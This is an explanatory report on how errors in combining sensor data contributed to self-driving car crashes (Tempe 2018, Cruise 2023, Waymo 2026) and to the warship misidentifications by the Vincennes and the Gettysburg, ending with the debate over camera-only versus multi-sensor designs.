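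FADE simulates 16 kinds of camera fault and 8 kinds of lidar fault. It runs each scenario with and without the fault, and counts a safety violation only if the run without the fault was safe. Violations include collisions, blocking other road users, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. The table gives the average number of violations from 100 scenarios per fault.

| Fault | Camera | Lidar |
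|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned from its correct angle | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor moved from its correct position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Apollo could compensate for a displaced camera but not for a displaced lidar. This fits what Tahiraj and colleagues found with learned detectors, even though Apollo combines its sensors differently. Some camera faults were still serious. A broken lens caused 34.2 violations, and a colour shift caused 9.4 because Apollo misread traffic lights. Lidar can't help Apollo read traffic lights because it doesn't record colour.

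The lidar figures are close to a worst case because FADE adjusts the size and direction of each fault to make a violation more likely. It found fewer violations when it chose the size and direction at random. The comparison between sensors also depends on the ranges FADE searches, since comparing a large lidar shift with a small camera shift would be unfair.

Tian and colleagues then tried to recreate some of the failures with a real vehicle, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, they reproduced 60% of the selected failures caused by a partly covered camera lens, 82% of those caused by a turned lidar and 92% of those caused by strong light on both sensors. These percentages show that the simulated failures were mostly realistic. They aren't failure rates for the vehicle, because the researchers selected only cases that had already failed in simulation.

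### When both sensors make the same mistake

Strong light is especially serious because it affects the camera and the lidar at the same time, so neither can fill in what the other has lost. Heavy snow can also affect both. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticises earlier methods for simulating damage to only one of the two sensors at a time.

A shared cause of error also makes agreement between sensors weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian once in 100 times. If their errors are independent, both miss the pedestrian once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that a low sun also blinds both together once in 200 times. Tests of each sensor alone would show its miss rate rising only from 1% to about 1.5%, but both sensors would now wrongly report a clear road about 51 times in 10,000, roughly fifty times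 as often as before.

Weather, a shared clock, a bad realignment or deliberate interference could cause two sensors to make the same error. Deliberate interference is harder to allow for, because an attacker can choose conditions that past data doesn't cover. In all these cases, a rule for handling disagreement won't help, because the sensors agree.

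## What part did wrong integration play in self-driving car accidents?

Wrong integration contributed to at least two serious self-driving car crashes, one in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and one in San Francisco in October 2023. In both, the sensors detected a person well before the impact, but the software didn't keep or use a reliable record of where that person was. Two other crashes, one with a fire truck and one at an intersection where police were directing traffic, are harder to judge because the public accounts come from the companies involved.

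Real crashes give weaker evidence about causes than simulated ones. With a tool like FusED, researchers can replay a simulated crash and change only the fusion rule. After a real crash, investigators have one set of recordings and usually have to infer which error caused it. A few well-documented crashes also can't show how often integration errors cause accidents.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with one lidar unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. It was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second), the speed limit. A human operator sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over in an emergency. The road was dark but had street lighting, and there was no crosswalk where she was crossing.

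The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the following sequence.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
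| 5.2 | Unknown object (by lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (by lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
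| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its type. For example, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary, and as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. This removed the best evidence that the woman was crossing. If she was walking at 1.4 metres per second, a normal pace, she moved about 3.6 metres, nearly the width of a lane, between the lidar detections at 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact. Comparing two positions that far apart would have shown clearly which way she was going.

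According to the NTSB, the system tracked the woman until the crash. But the part that predicted her path no longer used the successive detections of her as a series. This was a failure to combine evidence over time, on the border between tracking and prediction.

The system may also have lost the radar's estimate of her speed. The radar made that estimate 5.6 seconds before impact, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the system treated her as a new object and couldn't determine her speed. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a fusion scheme that favoured some tracking methods over others and considered how recent each observation was. It doesn't explain how the scheme handled the radar's estimate, so this part of the failure is less certain.

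The two NTSB documents differ slightly on why the system never classified her as a pedestrian. The *Vehicle Automation Report* says it was because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, which the design hadn't allowed for. The final report says that the system assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, but could still predict that they would cross if it continuously classified them as pedestrians and observed their movement.

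### What happened in the last second

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer to the right of the woman, whom it had classified as a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds, she was directly in the car's path and that plan no longer worked.

Uber had limited how hard the system could brake, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a crash required more than these limits allowed, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If the system still couldn't avoid the crash after the delay, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

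The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked only after the collision.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows how much the late prediction and the delay mattered. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's limits. At 1.2 seconds, it was about 22 metres away, too close to stop within those limits. If it had still braked at once, with braking building up at the faster rate Uber allowed after the crash, it would have slowed to about 23 mph by impact. The calculation ignores any delay in the brakes, so the true margins were smaller.

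After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep using an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. It also removed the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software. It told the NTSB that the system classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

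This is good evidence that the sensors had collected enough information to avoid the crash. It doesn't show how much the tracking change contributed, because the new version included several other changes. The result also comes from Uber, which had an interest in showing that it had fixed the problem.

### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, then up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

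The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

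Uber had also removed two safeguards. It had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command took priority.

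The software's failure to classify the woman and predict her path appears in the findings only as a risk that Uber had not managed adequately. That emphasis is reasonable for a test car, which has an operator because its software is expected to make mistakes. It would be less reasonable for a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

### A siren and a fire truck

In August 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, collided with a fire truck in San Francisco. The crash injured the taxi's passenger, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to scale back its operations (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*).

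This car could detect sirens as well as see the road. According to Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023), buildings hid the fire truck until it was very close to the intersection. The car identified the siren as soon as the sound was distinguishable from background noise, and the truck almost as soon as it came into view. But the truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, which made its path harder to predict. The car detected the risk of a collision and braked, but too late.

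If this account is right, both senses worked and the main failure was in prediction. But the account is the company's own, published during its investigation, and it lacks the details needed to check that conclusion. It gives no speeds, distances or times, including how long before the truck appeared the car identified the siren. It also leaves out whether the car slowed down in response to the siren.

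Those details matter because a siren is most useful when the emergency vehicle is still out of sight. If the car identified the siren several seconds earlier and kept going at the same speed, it failed to act on a useful warning. If the siren became distinguishable only as the truck appeared, the sound could have added little, and better fusion might not have helped. Cruise said the car identified the siren as soon as it was distinguishable, but that doesn't settle the question, because a poor detector would need a louder siren to distinguish it.

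Cruise also said its cars had encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times in San Francisco in the first seven months of 2023. That suggests such collisions were unusual, but it doesn't help explain why this one happened.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman on a crosswalk in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then moved forward again, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She was seriously injured, and the Nissan's driver fled.

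Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical causes and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, and Koopman, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timings into one timeline. The table lists the main events, timed in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the woman.

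| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane and enters the Nissan's |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car's tracking of her becomes intermittent |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | The Cruise car correctly classifies her for the last time |
| −0.25 | It begins to brake and steer, at 19.1 mph |
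| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and classifies the impact as a side collision |
| 1.78 | It stops briefly |
| 1.83 | It begins to move forward again |
| 5.8 | A difference in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to a final stop |

The evidence about this crash is unusually detailed, but it isn't fully independent. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise, which removed large parts of the technical analysis before publishing it. Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible. Findings that reflect badly on the car therefore deserve more trust than those that excuse it.

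### How a frontal impact became a side collision

After detecting an impact, the car's software estimated whether it had happened at the front, rear, left or right, partly from where it had tracked nearby objects just before the impact. Exponent found that the lidar sensors used for this tracking could by then detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car instead of in front of it.

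The software treated a side collision as less serious than a frontal one. The car tried to pull over into the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't classify the car's position as a suitable place to stop.

Other sensors had evidence that could have corrected the mistake.

| Sensor | What it recorded | How the software used it |
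|---|---|---|
| Lidar | A raised leg, bent towards the next lane | Placed the woman beside the car |
| Left side camera | Her feet and lower legs, from the impact until the final stop | Briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them |
| Wheel sensors | The left rear wheel turning differently from the others | Entered a fault state and stopped the car |

The car stopped dragging the woman only because its software misinterpreted the wheel data. According to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, a wheel was spinning on the woman's leg, but the software diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor. Without that diagnosis, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). This resembles a binding error, because the software detected a real difference in wheel speed and attributed it to the wrong cause.

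Cruise's remote operators may have understood the situation sooner. They connected to the car's video and audio within about five seconds. According to Cruise's interview notes, one operator said they could see and hear the bumps, and another saw that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't interview either operator to confirm this. If the notes are accurate, the car's cameras and microphones had captured enough for a person to recognise that something was badly wrong.

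The car dragged the woman because it misjudged her position. According to Exponent, the loss of her classification as a pedestrian was not the cause. After a collision, the software treated everything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as if it might be a person, so losing the classification didn't change its response.

Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The car had signaled that morning that one of its cameras needed recalibration, but technicians cleaned the sensors and completed the calibration tests before the crash. In the Tempe crash, the system also reported no sensor failures, and Uber had calibrated the sensors five days earlier. Both crashes fit the pattern of a system that combines signals wrongly while its sensors are working.

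### Could the Cruise car have avoided hitting her?

The dragging and the first impact had different causes. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the woman. It estimated that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and then just over 1 second to brake to a stop from the Cruise car's speed. The Nissan hit her only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did.

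Exponent also said that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been early enough. By that calculation, the software had more than 2 seconds to react to the Nissan's collision. The published text doesn't explain the difference, though the passages that Cruise removed might explain it.

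The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman argues that this was enough time to stop, but the car could have stopped only if its software had ordered braking the moment she landed, without taking any time to detect her. Braking slightly later could still have made the impact less severe, but Exponent didn't calculate by how much.

Koopman has a stronger argument about what happened earlier. At 4.8 seconds before impact, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision between them. The software checked whether either path would cross the self-driving car's, but not whether the two might collide with each other. The positions and paths were accurate at that point, so this was a failure of prediction rather than fusion.

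The car had also accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was still crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be clear before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the extra speed left less time to respond when something unexpected happened. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down or take other action as necessary to protect a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

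After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, she tumbled over its hood and roof, and the Cruise software detected her only intermittently. The car finally braked in response to an unidentified object in its way, then waited only about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman argues that it should have waited for a remote operator, and that software shouldn't lose all record of a person who has just been struck a few feet away.

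Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and says it updated the software to address the underlying problems. Its public summary doesn't describe the changes or any test of them on the recorded data, so there is no public equivalent of Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash.

### A police signal that no longer held

A crash involving Waymo, another robotaxi company, shows a failure to integrate information over time, with no apparent disagreement between sensors. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the company's recall filing. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car reached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand, and it stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car moved forward. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

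*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives the same outline in less detail. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November 2026 and filed the recall on 19 November, the same day it filed a separate recall for closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, its entire driverless fleet.

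The car recognised the officer's signal and obeyed it at first, but the signal stopped affecting the car's behaviour while it still applied. This wasn't a failure to detect a person or to match one sensor's reading with another's.

The published accounts don't explain why. The software may have deleted its track of the officer, along with the instruction, which would be a failure to maintain information over time. Or it may have kept the track but treated the instruction as expired once the officer was out of sight and the road seemed clear, which would be a planning error.

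Remembering an officer's instruction is harder than tracking a hidden car, because an instruction has no speed or position to predict. The software needs a rule for when the instruction expires, such as when the officer gives a new signal or the traffic lights apply again. Keeping an instruction for too long could leave a car blocking the intersection after the officer has gone.

### How much was integration?

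One way to separate the causes is to ask what would have happened if the software had kept an accurate record of each object over time and nothing else had changed. The table gives a judgement for each event and lists the two stages of the October crash separately.

| Event | Likely effect of accurate integration | Other main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Might have prevented the crash | Supervision, prediction and the braking delay |
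| Fire truck | Unknown | Prediction, according to Cruise |
| October 2023, first impact | Might have made it less severe | The Nissan's driver, prediction and speed |
| October 2023, dragging | Would probably have prevented it | The map error and the decision to move again |
| Waymo | Might have prevented the crash | Possibly a planning rule |

The evidence for wrong integration as a cause is strongest in the Cruise dragging accident. Exponent named the car's false detection of a side collision as the root cause, even though Cruise was paying for the analysis. If the car had located the collision correctly, it would have made an emergency stop. But planning and mapping were also at fault, because a correct map or a rule to wait for a remote operator would probably also have kept the car where it was.

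In the Tempe crash, poor supervision was the largest cause, since an attentive operator could probably have made up for the software's errors. Keeping the woman's earlier positions would have helped, but might not have been enough, because the system assumed that a bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and the wrong classification could still have outweighed the evidence of her movement. The braking delay then removed the last chance to make the crash less severe.

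For the first impact in October, continuous tracking might have let the car brake a little earlier. Recognising the danger before the Nissan hit the woman would have given it much more time, but that required better prediction.

The part that wrong integration played in the fire truck and Waymo crashes is less certain. For the fire truck crash, the most useful missing fact is how much time passed between the car identifying the siren and being able to see the truck. For the Waymo crash, it is whether the software still had a record of the officer when the car moved.

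## How did warships attach the wrong identity to an aircraft?

In the car crashes, the software lost track of people or misjudged where they were. A warship can track an aircraft accurately and still shoot it down by mistake if someone attaches the wrong identity to the track. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. In 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg shot down one of the US Navy's own jets and narrowly missed another. Both ships used Aegis, a combat system that links radar and other sensors to displays and missile controls.

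### Joining an identity to a position

Radar shows where an aircraft is and how it is moving, but gives little information about what it is. The radar operators on the Vincennes couldn't even tell a large aircraft from a small one.

Warships identify aircraft mostly through identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* classes this as a cooperative method, meaning it depends on the aircraft's reply. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

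The replies come in several modes. Military and civilian aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) warns that no mode except the encrypted Mode IV is enough to decide whether to fire.

Data links add tracks from other ships and aircraft. The system must determine which of these match its own tracks and which track each IFF reply belongs to. Attaching a reply to the wrong track is a binding error, like a model giving a square the colour of a nearby circle.

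### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the southern Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iran's air force also used the airport and had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Seven minutes after takeoff, two missiles from the Vincennes hit the airliner.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation. His team recovered the ship's data tapes and compared them with what the crew had reported.

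| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, and no other mode | Mode II, code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | Descending, and 7,800 feet in the ship's later report |
| Speed | About 380 knots near the end | 445 knots in the ship's later report |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide airway, 3.4 miles from its centre | Off the centre line and moving into an attack position |

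The first row describes the identity error. The sailor who identified contacts had a separate display for IFF replies. To question an aircraft, he "hooked" its symbol on his screen and set a range gate to limit the display to replies from a certain distance. Like the gate that a car's tracker uses to rule out unlikely matches, the range gate determined which signals could be considered, though it did a different job.

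The gate didn't follow the hooked aircraft, so he had to move it by hand. According to the U.S. Department of Defense report, he hooked Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds while the gate stayed near the airport. At 300 knots, roughly the airliner's speed early in the flight, an aircraft covers 7.5 nautical miles (14 kilometres) in that time, so he ended up listening for replies several miles from the aircraft he had selected. When a Mode II reply appeared, he assumed it came from the hooked aircraft and announced an F-14.

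Aegis's main computer attached IFF replies to numbered tracks, and it never attached a Mode II reply to Flight 655. The separate display could show replies that the computer hadn't matched to any track, which the operator had to match himself. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the gate follow the hooked aircraft.

The source of the reply is less certain. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with a Mode II transponder, so Flight 655 almost certainly didn't send it. The weather that day had created a duct, a layer of air that carries radio signals unusually far, and the investigators concluded that the ship could have picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. They listed an F-14, an F-4 fighter and a C-130 transport as candidates. In *The Fog of War* (2018), the Navy historian Cox considers an F-14 most likely. But General George Crist, who headed US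 Central Command, wrote in his review of the investigation that nobody could verify the source.

The crew had chances to catch the error. Another operator queried the aircraft again after the F-14 report and got only a Mode III reply. Someone also checked the airline schedule but didn't find the flight, which Cox attributes partly to the darkness in the control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's 27-minute delay. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Captain William Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. By then the crew had labelled the track as an F-14 on a large shared screen, where the wrong identity looked like any other information about the aircraft.

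### Why did the crew think it was diving?

The false reports of a descent came later, in roughly the last half minute before Rogers decided to fire. The large screens couldn't show altitude, but the smaller readouts at the operators' consoles could, and they would have shown the airliner climbing. Rogers's air-defence adviser had one of these readouts directly in front of him but passed on the reports of a descent without checking it.

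Fogarty's team suggested that the operator who made the reports had mixed up range and altitude, or that stress had led him to fit new information to his belief that the aircraft was an F-14. They also explained why several people remembered the figure of 7,800 feet. The airliner passed through about that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

Cox's explanation is a different identity error. The Vincennes first called the airliner track 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, called it 4131, and the computer correctly recognised the two as the same aircraft and kept the second number. The number 4474 then passed to a US Navy jet far away over the Gulf of Oman. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and received a correct report that it was descending, but the number now referred to the jet.

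The U.S. Department of Defense report says that no such mix-up occurred in the data link, because no two aircraft shared the number 4131. But that doesn't rule out someone asking about the old number. The tapes show that one operator on the Vincennes briefly selected the new track 4474, which was moving at 448 knots, very close to the 445 knots the ship later reported for the airliner. The match is suggestive but could be a coincidence, and investigators couldn't recover what Rogers or his adviser had selected on their consoles.

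### Did the wrong identity decide the outcome?

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the IFF error wasn't critical. Without it, the aircraft would still have been an unidentified contact from Iran, which the crew had standing orders to treat as a presumed enemy. It was also flying towards the ship and not answering radio warnings. Crowe doubted that the altitude reports were decisive either, but Crist thought the last one might have been pivotal.

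Crowe's argument probably understates the effect of the IFF error. He treats it as one piece of evidence among several, but the investigation's medical advisers thought that once the crew believed the aircraft was an F-14, this belief distorted what they reported. If the advisers were right, the crew would also have been less likely to report a descent without the false Mode II reply. The crew of the USS Sides, whose displays did not show that reply, saw a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code. Their captain judged it no threat to his ship, and two of the crew thought it was an airliner.

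Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. Fogarty still found that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he used and the time he had. Rogers first learned of the possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before his decision, while he was directing the fight with the gunboats.

### Gettysburg: the right identity never reached the track

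On 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. The group had attacked Houthi targets in Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. As US jets returned to the carrier, the Gettysburg's crew mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets for cruise missiles and fired at both. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but didn't fire, according to Air Force Times.

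The ship had several ways to recognise a friendly jet. Its IFF system could query the aircraft, and the jet could report its position and identity over Link 16, a military data network. The cooperative engagement capability (CEC) combined radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into one shared picture, and the IFF replies then had to be matched to that picture.

Investigators found problems with most of these. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes their list of intermittent IFF faults. The system showed stale replies, failed to show replies in the newer Mode 5, and failed to correlate IFF with CEC. A correct reply could therefore reach the ship without identifying the track the crew was watching. Link 16 had also failed repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter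 landed, and the group's radar aircraft was having radar trouble.

The public excerpts don't show which IFF fault affected the two jets. The longest Link 16 outage that evening lasted about three hours. According to Air Force Times, it ended more than two hours before the shooting, so it can't explain the error by itself. Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* says that CEC was completely down, but the findings quoted by The War Zone describe a different problem, a failure to match IFF with CEC.

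An operator on the Vincennes had attached a false identity to a track, while the systems on the Gettysburg left the jets marked "unknown" and people misidentified them.

### What "unknown" was worth

A new team had just taken over in the Gettysburg's control room, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that it didn't know about the IFF malfunction. This matters because a missing identity is strong evidence that an aircraft isn't friendly only if the system normally identifies friendly aircraft.

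As an invented example, suppose a track is equally likely to be a friendly jet or a missile, and missiles always appear as unknown. If a working system fails to identify one friendly jet in 100, an unknown track has a 99% chance of being a missile. If a faulty system fails to identify half of them, the chance falls to 67%, so one unknown track in three is a friendly jet. The same label can therefore justify very different levels of confidence. The crew saw "unknown" and believed that IFF and Link 16 were working.

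They also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The Gettysburg hadn't helped plan the strike and had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a shortage of fuel ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The crew therefore had little independent knowledge to check their screens against.

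### Faulty integration or faulty judgement?

The Navy's public statements emphasise human causes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, the cruiser crew's failure to challenge mistakes, and poor cohesion across the group. It doesn't mention IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failure contributed, although its own account includes the IFF and radar malfunctions. Both statements could be narrowly true, since software that fails to match a reply to a track isn't a mechanical failure, but a reader could easily conclude that the equipment had worked.

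One crew's carelessness can't explain the IFF fault, because it was also found on other ships. A Navy official told reporters that the problem wasn't limited to cruisers and existed "across the board". Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident on correcting Aegis deficiencies, though that sum covers more than the IFF fault and so doesn't measure how serious it was.

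However, the faults explain only why the jets appeared as unknown, not why the crew decided that unknown aircraft approaching a carrier were cruise missiles when the carrier's own jets were returning. The investigators found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available to him, and The Washington Times says that "multiple data points" should have shown the jets were friendly. In the same minute as the first shot, a legal officer with the carrier group noticed friendly markings on a supposed cruise missile. So at least one display in the group seems to have shown the right identity, though perhaps too late to help the captain.

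The judgement errors also began before the captain's decision. According to The War Zone, the crew hadn't properly reported the system failures to their superiors. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the investigators blamed the captain most, but also blamed people at several levels for trusting the ship's technology too much and not raising concerns. After someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer monitoring the battle for the carrier group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

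The Navy judged the two captains differently partly because it applied different standards. In 1988 it considered the information that Rogers had actually used, most of which came from his crew and pointed to an attack. For the Gettysburg, it considered everything available to the captain, whether or not he had used it. Rogers would look worse if judged on everything available to him, because his own ship's displays showed the correct altitude and IFF code. The Gettysburg's captain might look better if judged only on the information he used, but the Navy redacted so much of the public report that it doesn't show exactly what his crew had told him.

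## Do more sensors help, and what should a machine do when they disagree?

Companies disagree about whether adding another kind of sensor is worth the extra errors and complexity. Tesla's driver-assistance software uses only cameras, while Waymo and most other self-driving companies combine cameras with lidar and radar.

### The argument over cameras alone

In May 2021 Tesla announced that it would stop fitting radar to the Model 3 and Model Y cars it built in the US, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had explained why the month before, in a post that CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Shares A Bit More Detail About Tesla FSD's Pure Vision* (2021) reproduces. "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" he asked. He thought vision was much more precise, so Tesla should improve it instead of fusing it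 with radar. In another post, which Teslarati quotes, he said that cameras supply several orders of magnitude more data per second than radar, which had to improve the overall signal enough to justify the complexity of integrating it.

Several Tesla engineers had warned Elon Musk against removing radar, according to a Washington Post report described in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*.

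In August 2025 Musk went further and said that lidar and radar make cars less safe because of "sensor contention". Teslarati's *Elon Musk argues lidar and radar make self driving cars more dangerous* reports his argument that if these sensors disagree with the cameras, it's unclear which to rely on, and that this ambiguity adds risk. He also said Tesla had turned off the radars in its cars to increase safety.

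Waymo says that different sensors detect things the others miss. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, called lidar and radar "an additional safety net" in an interview reported by Mathews (2025) in *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model*. He showed a video in which lidar detected people about to step into the road and the cameras didn't. Waymo chose the example, so it shows that lidar can help but not how often. Cost has also become a weaker objection to lidar. Dara Khosrowshahi, the chief executive of Uber, said that a solid-state lidar unit now costs $500, but added that he could be wrong about needing one.

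Musk is right that disagreement between sensors is a problem. It led to some of the simulated Openpilot crashes that Zhong and colleagues found, and Wang and colleagues showed that badly delayed lidar data can be worse than none. But removing a sensor ends the disagreement without correcting the error that caused it. If glare hides a truck from the camera and the car has no radar, the software has no reading that contradicts the camera.

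His main example was also wrong. He said that Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways because of sensor contention, but Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing them on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. It has since paused them everywhere, because California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that several cars had entered a construction closure and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Nothing in that account suggests that the sensors disagreed.

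### How much a second sensor adds

Suppose two equally good sensors measure the distance to the same car, and each has an error variance of σ². Let r be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The variance of the average reading is:

¼ × (σ² + σ² + 2rσ²) = σ² × (1 + r) ÷ 2

Adding a second sensor halves the variance if the two sensors' errors are independent, but reduces it by only a tenth if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. A system that assumes independence will report that the variance has halved in both cases, so it will be overconfident when the errors are correlated. The figures in the table are calculated for errors that follow a bell curve.

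| Correlation (r) | True variance, compared with one sensor | Variance the system reports | Truth falls outside the system's 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 5% of the time |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 50% | 14% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 17% |

Adding more sensors of the same kind doesn't remove the error they share. If n sensors each have error variance σ², and the correlation between any two sensors' errors is r, the variance of their average is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n, which never falls below rσ². If r is 0.5, ten sensors still leave 55% of the original variance, and no number of them can match two independent ones.

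The best argument for mixing kinds of sensor is that different kinds are less likely to make the same errors. Two cameras facing a low sun will probably make similar errors, whereas glare doesn't affect radar. This also weakens Musk's point about data rates, because a second camera supplies far more data than a radar but adds little accuracy if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

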